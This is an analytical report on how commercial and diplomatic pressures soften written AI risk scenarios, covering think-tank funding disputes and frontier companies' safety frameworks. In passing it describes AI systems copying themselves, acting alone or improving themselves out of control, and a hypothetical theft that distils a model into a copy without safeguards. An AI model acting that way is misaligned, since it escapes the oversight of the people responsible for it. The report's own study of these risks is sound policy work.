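# How commercial and diplomatic sensitivities shape which AI risk scenarios get written down

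## What an AI risk scenario contains and how it can be softened

An AI risk scenario is a written account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. It can be one line in a company policy or many pages that follow an imagined future month by month. The practice is older than AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews how finance, aviation, the nuclear industry and biological laboratories assess risk, and proposes ten techniques for AI companies. One of them is scenario analysis, in which people develop possible futures and then examine each one for dangers.

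Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, write scenarios for their safety frameworks. These are published policies on the severe risks a company tracks and what it will do when its models reach set levels of capability. Think tanks and government departments also write scenarios, as do the designers of wargames, in which people play decision-makers facing a crisis. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for every systemic risk they identify.

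Readers of AI risk scenarios want different things from them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is for security teams deciding which defence to build first, people who design tests of AI models, company managers deciding on a release, and regulators setting limits. Diplomats and voters also read scenarios, usually in shorter versions.

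An author can have good reason to worry about all these readers, and may lose a contract, a market or a seat at a negotiation over a story in which a named government steals from a named company. Softening means removing or blurring relevant content in a scenario for a commercial or diplomatic reason. To recognise it, one needs to know what a full scenario looks like.

### The parts of a full scenario

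A full scenario has seven parts: an actor, a capability of the AI system, a route to the harm, a target, an outcome, a date and a probability.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how most of these fit together. They begin with the actor, the target and the "vector", their word for the type of attack. For actors they use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They then break the attack into steps and estimate four quantities, which multiply:

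expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a made-up example, 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding and causing $10 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. The researchers use ranges collected from experts rather than single figures, and run simulations over them. The experts account for AI capability in their estimates. They might be told the hardest coding task a model can solve, then estimate how likely a crime group using that model is to develop a given piece of malware.

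Few scenarios are this complete. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe AI catastrophe in "comparatively vague" terms, without the steps that lead from today's systems to the harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits by what a model can do and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. Because vagueness is normal in this literature, it is poor evidence by itself that anyone softened a scenario. Some scenarios also lack a part because it doesn't apply to them. For example, if an AI system escapes its developer's control with no attacker involved, there is no hostile state to name.

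### Seven ways of softening

An author who wants to say less has several ways to do it. From mildest to most severe, they are:

1. Invented name. A fictional state or company replaces the real one, and the rest of the story stays as it was.
2. General class. "A nation-state actor" stands where the name stood. The EU chapter describes one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.
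3. Pooled results. The author merges several cases into one total. Under California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, a state office must from 2027 report each year on serious AI incidents in "anonymized and aggregated" form.
4. Hedged wording. "Could", "significant" or "in the coming years" takes the place of a number, a date or a flat assertion. The EU chapter accepts "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate of risk.
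5. Exclusion by scope. The author defines the subject so that the awkward case falls outside it. SB 53 leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply in full and never write a scenario about it.
6. Redaction. The author deletes text from the public version of a document and keeps it in a fuller one.
7. Non-publication. The public gets nothing. SB 53 has large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and exempts those assessments from California's public records law.

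These laws illustrate the forms softening can take, but whether an omission counts as softening depends on the reason for it, and legislators may have had good reasons.

The order reflects how much content each method usually removes, not how easily a reader can notice the removal. A redaction leaves a visible gap, and SB 53 requires the company to describe and justify it as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Because a scope clause leaves no such gap, someone who reads a long and careful document about misuse by criminals may never wonder why it omits governments.

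### One theft in five versions

Take an invented case, in which a state steals a company's model through a customer's account. All the names are made up, but in the full version the reader should treat them as real:

> Before the end of 2028, Vastria's foreign intelligence service takes over an administrator's account at Tellmark, a shipping insurer and one of Corvane's largest customers. The service uses the account to send tens of millions of queries to Corvane's best model and trains a copy on the answers. The copy has the original's skill at finding software flaws but none of its safeguards. Within a year, Vastria uses the copy to shut two foreign ports. The probability of this scenario is 15 percent.

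All seven parts are there. Now the author softens it by degrees.

*Invented state.* "Redland" replaces Vastria. Nothing else changes.

A scenario can describe the actors and targets only by class, without naming them: "Before the end of 2028, a well-resourced state takes over a large customer's account at a frontier AI company, uses it to train a copy of the company's best model, and uses the copy to shut two foreign ports. The probability is 15 percent."

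The pooled and hedged version reads, "Sophisticated actors may seek to acquire advanced AI capabilities through a range of channels, including legitimate access. Such activity could have significant consequences for critical infrastructure."

*Redacted.* "Corvane assessed the risk of unauthorised access to its models. [Passage removed.] Corvane considers the remaining risk acceptable."

| Can the reader tell... | Full | Invented state | Classes only | Pooled and hedged | Redacted |
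|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| which government to watch? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| that the thief is a state? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| which customer should check its accounts? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| how the thief gets in? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| by when, and how likely? | Yes | Yes | For a broader event | No | No |
| later on, whether the author was right? | Yes | Only by guessing who Redland is | For a broader event | No | No |

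Each way of softening a scenario affects different readers. Corvane's security team can work almost as well from "Redland" as from Vastria, because it needs the same defenses either way. A foreign ministry that wants to know whom to warn loses the most important detail as soon as "Redland" replaces the country's name. Tellmark loses out when general classes replace specific names, because the scenario no longer prompts its staff to check their own administrator accounts.

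Replacing the names with classes also changes what the 15 percent means. The chance that some state robs some company in this way can't be lower than the chance that Vastria robs Corvane through Tellmark, and is probably much higher. An author who makes this change but keeps the same figure has understated the risk, perhaps without noticing.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that hedging a prediction with the word "significantly" makes it much harder to falsify, and that its author learns much less from it. If a model instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, a review can start at once.

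Accounts of real events can come close to a full scenario. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The accusation includes an actor, a route, a target and a scale, and it needs no probability because it describes past events. The named companies are also Anthropic's rivals, and a company presumably has less to lose by naming a rival than by naming a customer whose account a thief has used.

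### Five reasons for leaving something out

A commercial reason is the fear of losing a sale, a customer, an investor or an advantage over competitors. A diplomatic reason is the fear of losing a government's goodwill or the access that comes with it. An omission counts as softening here if it is made for either of these reasons. The other three reasons for an omission are legal, security-related and methodological.

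Legal reasons are the most obvious. A statute, contract or court order may forbid the author from publishing, or a lawyer may expect a libel suit.

The security reason for softening a scenario is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He described several forms, and the Tellmark story could contain at least three. Instructions for writing queries that evade Corvane's monitoring would be a data hazard. The general idea of getting in through a customer would be an idea hazard, because a capable thief can work out the details. Even if everybody already knew that insurers guard their accounts badly, a prominent scenario on the subject could still be an attention hazard, because it would save a thief from having to search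 for a weakness. Bostrom warns that hiding an idea can also be risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

His full list goes beyond the security sense. It includes an "intellectual property hazard", in which a rival obtains a firm's secrets, and an "embarrassment hazard", in which disclosure damages a reputation. By that definition, a company that withholds bad news to protect its brand is also managing an information hazard. Because the term can so easily justify commercial secrecy, this report uses it only for true information that would help someone do harm if published.

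Critics most easily forget the methodological reasons for changing or leaving out details in a scenario. A wargame designer may invent a country so that players reason from the rules rather than recent news, or so that the game is fair to everyone. Detail can also make an estimate worse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that experts asked whether a state will get into a network at all can draw on everything they know. If the question is split into narrow steps, the list will miss some ways in. Each expert may also picture a different attack, in which case their combined numbers don't describe a coherent event. Sometimes an author leaves out a detail because they don't know it. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for imagining AI harms systematically, starts from the difficulty that many of them "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined".

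### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

One omission can serve several of these purposes at once. Leaving out Tellmark's name protects Tellmark from the next thief and also protects Corvane's contract with Tellmark. If Corvane's lawyers then write "removed for security reasons", they are telling the truth but leaving out the fear of losing the account, a reason readers may respect less.

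The rules do little to separate commercial motives for redaction from safety and security ones. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The EU chapter lets companies remove material from the summaries they publish, either to keep safeguards effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information".

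One rough test is to ask who would gain from the missing words. Vastria already knows it is the thief, so it learns nothing from seeing its name. But attribution, the public statement of who was behind an act, can show the thief how the victim found out, which is a real security risk. The test can rule out some explanations for an omission, but it leaves most of the question open.

Another test is whether the blurring goes further than the stated reason requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's list of threat scenarios as general "for security reasons" and asks for more detail, including the causal pathways, with sensitive information redacted. The reviewers evidently thought the company could say more without helping an attacker. This does not show a commercial motive, since caution or lack of effort would produce the same vague list.

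Sometimes there is no written record of why a scenario was softened. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. After it began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Writers who expect an audience can similarly leave out a country that would be awkward to name before they start the first draft, and may later sincerely believe that it was never important.

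### Four ways to detect softening

The most direct way to detect softening is to compare a draft with the published text. If "Vastria" appears in the March draft and "a state actor" replaces it in the June report, somebody removed the name, and the dates may show whose review came in between. The comparison proves that the text changed but not why, because editors also cut for length and correct mistakes. It also misses anything the author decided to leave out before writing the draft.

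Comparing two reports on one event can show what one of them left out. If an outside investigator describes the route through Tellmark, and Corvane's own account omits it, then the fact was available to someone, though Corvane's author may not have known it at the time or been free to print it. The comparison also requires that the two authors had separate access to the facts. Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's accusation by reporting what Anthropic had written in its blog post, so a match between those two texts isn't evidence that Anthropic left nothing out.

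Testimony from insiders is the only one of the four that gives direct evidence of motive. A former employee can report that a manager said the name would upset a customer. But an insider may have seen only one meeting out of ten, may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or may have left angry. Testimony is much stronger if a document supports it.

A researcher can also look for omissions across a whole body of writing, for example by tallying which governments appear as attackers in five years of threat reports. The tally can expose a pattern that no single document would show, such as a state that never appears, but it needs to be compared with something. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that their example lists of actors, targets and vectors allow 560 combinations, and the companion study develops nine. Most of the others were left out because they were implausible, had little precedent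 or would have taken too long to model. Databases of AI incidents are an obvious source of comparison, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most probable or most severe. If report writers and journalists avoid the same country, comparing their work will not reveal the omission.

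## How funders bear on what think tanks write

Think tanks are research organisations that try to influence policy, and most depend on grants and donations. Funders can ask an author to cut a passage they dislike, but they seldom need to, because they have already chosen which study to pay for, and an author who hopes for another grant can usually guess what would annoy them.

### How much money there is

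The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* is the fullest public count of funding for American think tanks. It adds up the money that 50 prominent ones disclosed in annual reports and donor lists for 2019 to 2023. The institute is itself a think tank, whose mission is to expose the dangers of what it calls an overly militarised American foreign policy, and it chose which donors to count with that mission in mind.

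| Source of the money | Five-year total | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At least $1.49 billion | RAND, more than $1.4 billion |
| Foreign governments | More than $110 million | Atlantic Council, $20.8 million; Brookings Institution, $17.1 million |
| Large Pentagon contractors | More than $34.7 million | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million; Center for a New American Security, $6.6 million |

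RAND received nearly all of the money in the first row, and the other 49 think tanks shared roughly $90 million of federal money. RAND runs research centres for the US government and also works for it directly, so its income resembles a contractor's more than a charity's. It refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department.

The real totals are higher, because most think tanks publish ranges instead of exact sums and the researchers counted the bottom of each range. Eighteen of the 50 disclose no donors. The other 32 average about $900,000 a year each in foreign and contractor money, enough to pay several analysts.

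The institute could not afford to cover individuals, foundations and most private companies, so the count leaves them out. This is a serious gap for AI, because those donors have the most direct interest in how people write about it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published figures for one round of grants. In August 2026, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 winning projects, chosen from more than 400 applications. They share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project for six months of work, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The winners include the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that publishes no donor list, so the public knows of this grant because OpenAI announced it.

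### From the grant to the page

The application form for those grants, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), shows how a funder sets the topic. Applicants had to name the ideas from OpenAI's own policy paper that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so even critics had to start from OpenAI's proposals.

Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. Most of the winning projects are about jobs, taxes, benefits and public services, but a few deal with severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise an AI system that is improving itself out of control, and when companies and governments should warn one another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will design a way for countries to share information about AI and biological threats.

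OpenAI is funding work on loss of control, an unflattering subject for a frontier AI company. This is evidence against the simple claim that company funding prevents catastrophic scenarios from being written down. None of the 14 summaries describes a study of OpenAI's own conduct, though a call for papers on industrial policy was unlikely to attract one. The results are due in 2027.

Grant terms can be very tight. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private report on whether the United Arab Emirates should join an arms-control arrangement that had hindered the country's attempts to import drones. According to the Quincy Institute, the center's chief executive sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the finished study as likely to push the debate in the right direction. The institute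 says such cases are rare.

Some funders see drafts before publication. The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept the main argument. At the Center for American Progress, which had earlier received over $500,000 a year from the Emirates, staff drafted a statement on the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that called for consequences for Saudi Arabia, an Emirati ally. After staff argued over the draft by email, the center published a version that called only for "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. It is unclear whether the Emirati money influenced the change, since the argument was among the center's own staff.

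Usually there is no draft to compare, because the author has avoided the subject from the start. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of think tanks that write about nuclear weapons, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who had managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One, asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, answered "all the time". A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse the next grant.

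The interviewees disagreed about whether it helps to have many donors. One thought it gave analysts more freedom. Another said donors with conflicting interests pushed authors towards a bland consensus that offended none of them. If the second is right, a think tank that doesn't depend on any one funder can still end up hedging its scenarios so much that they are useless for prediction.

Funding also affects who works at think tanks. Phil Longman, who worked for 18 years at New America, a Washington think tank, told Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, that staff retreats turned into presentations for would-be donors and that people whose ideas were not "fundable" eventually left. Longman himself left in 2017 with a colleague, Barry Lynn, whose departure is the best-documented dispute of this kind.

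### New America and Google

Lynn ran Open Markets, a team at New America that studied monopolies, including those of big technology companies. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). Schmidt had also chaired New America's board.

The trouble began in June 2016, when Open Markets was about to hold a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren would be the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was due to meet Google's top lobbyist, and asked Lynn why nobody had told Google or his own colleagues about the event. He replied that he had told colleagues, that the event was public, and that his team did not normally warn companies about its work. He had also discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's annual conference,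 because it might make the organization's leaders uncomfortable. Slaughter answered that he was "imperilling" funding for others, and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Lynn applauded the fine in a 150-word statement. The New York Times reported that Schmidt told Slaughter he was displeased, and that the statement then disappeared from New America's website for a time. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave. They negotiated for two months over how to make Open Markets independent. Lynn then took the story to the Times, and Slaughter dismissed him on the day it appeared.

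Lynn said the decision came from Google. "People are so afraid of Google now," he told the Times, in remarks that Common Dreams (2017) reprinted.

Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the split "absolutely false". Her statement for New America (2017) attributed the split to Lynn's repeated refusal to follow its standards of openness and collegiality, and said that after ten years Google already knew his views on monopoly. The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017) reported a Google spokesperson's statement that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding and that the company had no role in the decision. Jonathan Soros, co-chair of New America's board, told staff the same in a letter and wrote that neither Google nor Schmidt had asked for any change to the research, according to the Benton Institute's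 summary, *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*.

The two accounts overlap. Slaughter complained that Lynn gave too little notice, but one purpose of the notice was to let New America warn its funders. In a recording that Cohen obtained, she told a staff meeting that courtesy requires giving a donor "a heads-up" before something really bad comes out. Google's money could therefore have mattered without Google threatening anything. New America was also short of cash and had forecast an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017.

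Some evidence supports Slaughter's side. The board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees he interviewed were confident of its intellectual independence, and Huggett found that people did not attribute Lynn's departure to funder pressure. But the board had commissioned the review itself, and Lynn's team had already left.

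Franklin Foer, then a New America fellow, was about to publish a book on the dangers of big technology companies when New America stopped being the main host of the book's New York launch and asked for a "balanced" panel. Foer later heard, at second hand, that New America's chief fundraiser had feared trouble with Google. A spokesman replied that people at the meeting in question remembered it differently, and that New America had funded the book and promoted it heavily.

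Afterwards, New America began to publish how much each donor gives and for what purpose. It adopted no policy on whether staff should warn donors, the question that had started the dispute.

### Sam Altman and Helen Toner

The second case concerns AI directly, and the pressure came through a board seat instead of a grant. In October 2023 Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI and also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That month CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that will harm the sender if they later back down.

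One of the paper's case studies covers the companies that make large language models. Toner and her co-authors contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which they thought had spurred rivals into "frantic corner-cutting", with the decision of its competitor Anthropic to hold back its chatbot, Claude. The case study names the companies in part of a risk scenario, where one company's release sets off a race that weakens safety work. Toner and her co-authors could have written "a leading developer" and lost little of the theory, but readers would not have known whose conduct to examine.

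Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner to object to the paper. In an email to colleagues, seen by the New York Times and described by Futurism, Altman said he had reprimanded her and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. His concern was partly legal and had some basis, because a regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company.

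Toner defended the paper as academic freedom. An essay in Fortune (2023) argued that directors owe their company loyalty and that Toner should have resigned from the board before writing about it. If so, a company could quiet an independent critic by offering her a board seat.

Soon after the dispute over the paper began, Altman tried to get Toner off the board, according to a Times report cited in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The New Yorker reported that he had played directors against one another to do it, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board dismissed Altman in November. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

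Altman conceded in March 2024, after an outside investigation, that he should have handled the disagreement "with more grace and care". Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) also reported the reply from Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, that deception and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable". The board did not fire Altman over a think-tank paper. In an interview that Fortune (2024) covered, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said that the press had overplayed the paper's role. She said that Altman lied to other directors after it came out, which gave them one more reason to distrust him, but that the board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. In May 2026, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that no single cause led to the dismissal, as Click2Houston's *In a trial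 pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Altman complained after the paper was published, so his complaint can't have softened it. Any effect would be on a later paper, by Toner or by someone else who sits on a company's board and had planned to name that company.

### Whether money changes what people write

Suppose that think tanks funded by arms makers tend to favour arms sales. The money may have changed what their analysts say, or the arms makers may have looked for analysts who already favoured arms sales and paid them to write more. In the second case nobody censors the analysts and they all write sincerely, but readers still meet one argument far more often than they otherwise would. Egeland and Pelopidas call this "perspective filtering", and they think it matters more than censorship.

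Most of the research can't show whether funding changes what think tanks write or goes to think tanks that already agree with the funder. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found "a clear correlation" between arms-industry funding and what think tanks recommended on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish cause. The Quincy Institute gives a similar warning about its totals for think tank funding, and adds that donors may seek out people who agree with them. Researchers writing about nuclear funding in Responsible Statecraft (2021) also pointed out that think tanks seldom disclose who paid for a particular report, so outsiders can't match a grant to a text.

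Egeland and Pelopidas come closest to showing that funding affects what think tanks write. They surveyed 45 of the world's top foreign-policy and defence think tanks, and every one had taken money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on those weapons for security. This shows how common the money is, but leaves no unfunded group for comparison. Their evidence of cause comes from interviews. One researcher lost a project after pressure from its main funder. Another worked at a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government, withdrew its money. The researcher blamed the closure on the think tank's critical work on nuclear deterrence. These are first-hand accounts of donors stopping work, but they come from a small sample, recruited partly through other interviewees' recommendations. Egeland and Pelopidas claim only to have made their hypothesis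 plausible, which seems right.

A better test would follow the same authors before and after a grant, or compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. OpenAI's 400 applicants would suit the second comparison if the company revealed who came close, although 14 winners is a small sample.

The evidence on AI is thinner still. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises an analysis of 100 news stories, in which researchers found 249 instances of companies trying to influence AI policy in their favour. One of the most common tactics was to promote the idea that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers did not measure whether these attempts succeeded, and they did not examine think-tank reports.

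Filtering by funders is especially hard to detect. If no funder will pay for a scenario in which a certain government or company causes the disaster, there is no draft, no deleted text and no insider who saw it removed. RUSI, a British defence think tank that is studying the problem, warns that such influence may involve no clear transaction. Only a count across many reports could show that such scenarios are missing.

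### Funders who fear catastrophe

The same reasoning applies to donors who think AI could end in disaster. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for AI policy work at RAND and CSET, and none of that money appears in the Quincy Institute's totals. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which the foundation had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Critics suspect a commercial interest behind the philanthropy because the foundation also has ties to Anthropic.

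A dispute over journalism brought the charge into the open in December 2025. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), NBC News had reported that OpenAI sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, not about the story's facts. The reporter was paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places young journalists in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk and was mentioned in the story. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI's complaint was fair, and it left readers better informed.

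Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates Tarbell's funding from what its fellows write, and that it never directs coverage. He said OpenAI was attacking the reporter because it could not answer the reporting. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Tarbell, said it is not involved in coverage decisions. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the publisher of The Verge told Tani that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Tani found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

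The firewall is a good answer to the charge that donors edit stories, but it doesn't prevent filtering, because a donor who pays for extra reporters on AI has already changed how much AI coverage there is. New America gave much the same assurance in 2017, when Slaughter told her staff that no funder had ever shaped its work. Sympathy with the cause is not a good enough reason to believe one organisation and not the other, but the evidence about them does differ. In an email, New America's chief executive connected a particular event to the loss of funding, and Tani reports nothing similar about Tarbell.

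Donors who fear catastrophe have no sales to protect, so they have less reason than a company to want names obscured. But they may prefer to fund more frightening scenarios, which would make it easier for a sincere author with a grim view to get their money. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to comment to Tani on the Tarbell arrangement because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

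## Which risks AI companies study and what their staff may publish

A frontier AI company has more control over research than a think tank's donor does. It employs the researchers and holds most of the data they need, and it can stop a paper before anyone outside sees it. It may be able to keep an awkward scenario out of print just by assigning its researchers other work.

### What company researchers write about

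*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then checked the remaining papers and kept 1,178. A model also sorted these into eight categories, such as testing, ethics and bias, and alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people intend). For most of the analysis, the researchers credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. By that measure, the companies wrote 1,527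 papers on generative AI and the universities wrote 3,578.

Company safety research focuses on alignment and testing, and most of it concerns models before release. To see who was studying what happens after release, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers, including those outside safety, for keywords in eight high-stakes areas. They found 67 company papers, or 4 percent of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6 percent. The companies wrote 6 papers on behavioural effects such as flattery and persuasion, and the universities wrote 16. None of these dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

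Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish findings that could help a plaintiff or deter a customer. They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, a school of thought about existential risk that focuses more on dangers in the model itself than on how people use it.

The totals are weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share is only about two percentage points higher. At the universities' rate, the companies would have written about 93 of these papers instead of 67. They would have written less than one extra paper on behavioural effects. The companies also devote more of their research to safety overall, 16 percent compared with 12 percent at universities.

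The separate areas are more informative. The rates here come from dividing the study's counts by each group's total.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
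| Behavioural effects | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Universities wrote about misinformation at almost three times the companies' rate, while companies wrote about accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. This difference looks commercial, because customers complain about wrong answers and a company that reduces them has a better product to sell, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't its customers. But the numbers are small, and some of them have explanations that aren't commercial. For instance, several of these universities have teaching hospitals, which would help to explain the gap in medicine.

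The keywords are also crude. Any paper with "hospital" or "clinician" in its abstract counts as medical, and only 26 percent of the papers classed as medical were safety research. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, although companies discuss persuasion in them.

Their argument about access to data is stronger than the one based on the 4 and 6 percent figures. Only the companies can see what millions of users ask and how the models answer, so one would expect them to lead research on harms after release. Universities have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few leaked or donated chat logs. If the companies still publish no more of this research than universities do, they may be holding back, or their researchers may have joined because they wanted to work on alignment. A count of published papers can't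 show which explanation is right, because it leaves out papers that a company blocked or that nobody proposed.

### What safety frameworks leave out

A company's safety framework is a more official statement of which risks it takes seriously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the third-placed company, G42, write its framework.

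Nine of the 12 companies track two to four kinds of risk. They choose mostly from the same short list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining what they had left out, and no company had a real process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list.

Cohere's stated reason for ignoring AI systems that copy themselves or act alone is that the research is immature and often "lacking clear theoretical threat models". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out Cohere and Nvidia for emphasizing risks in particular fields of use, while other companies concentrate on catastrophic risks.

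Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. That month, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five tests for the risks the company would track most closely. There must be a plausible route to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, and said it would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

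In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Oren Etzioni, founder of a nonprofit that detects AI fakes, told Fortune that one "has to wonder" whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Etzioni was guessing at the motive, and Google DeepMind's behaviour counts against his guess. Google has at least as large a consumer business to protect, yet five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

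The two decisions show how much freedom a company has when it writes its own criteria. Manipulating an election may kill nobody and have no obvious dollar cost, so a definition based on deaths and financial losses will tend to leave it out of scope.

In May 2026 OpenAI included manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and Californian law. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but sets no risk levels for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The laws seem to have led OpenAI to name manipulation as a risk, but not to write a usable scenario for it.

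xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a rare chance to compare a draft with the final text. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and the version it adopted in August 2025 did not. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The timing is suspicious, because the thresholds would have applied to a product already on sale. But xAI may also have decided that they were badly chosen.

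The current frameworks cover the following risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) complete the set.

| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control or self-improving AI | Mass manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | No |
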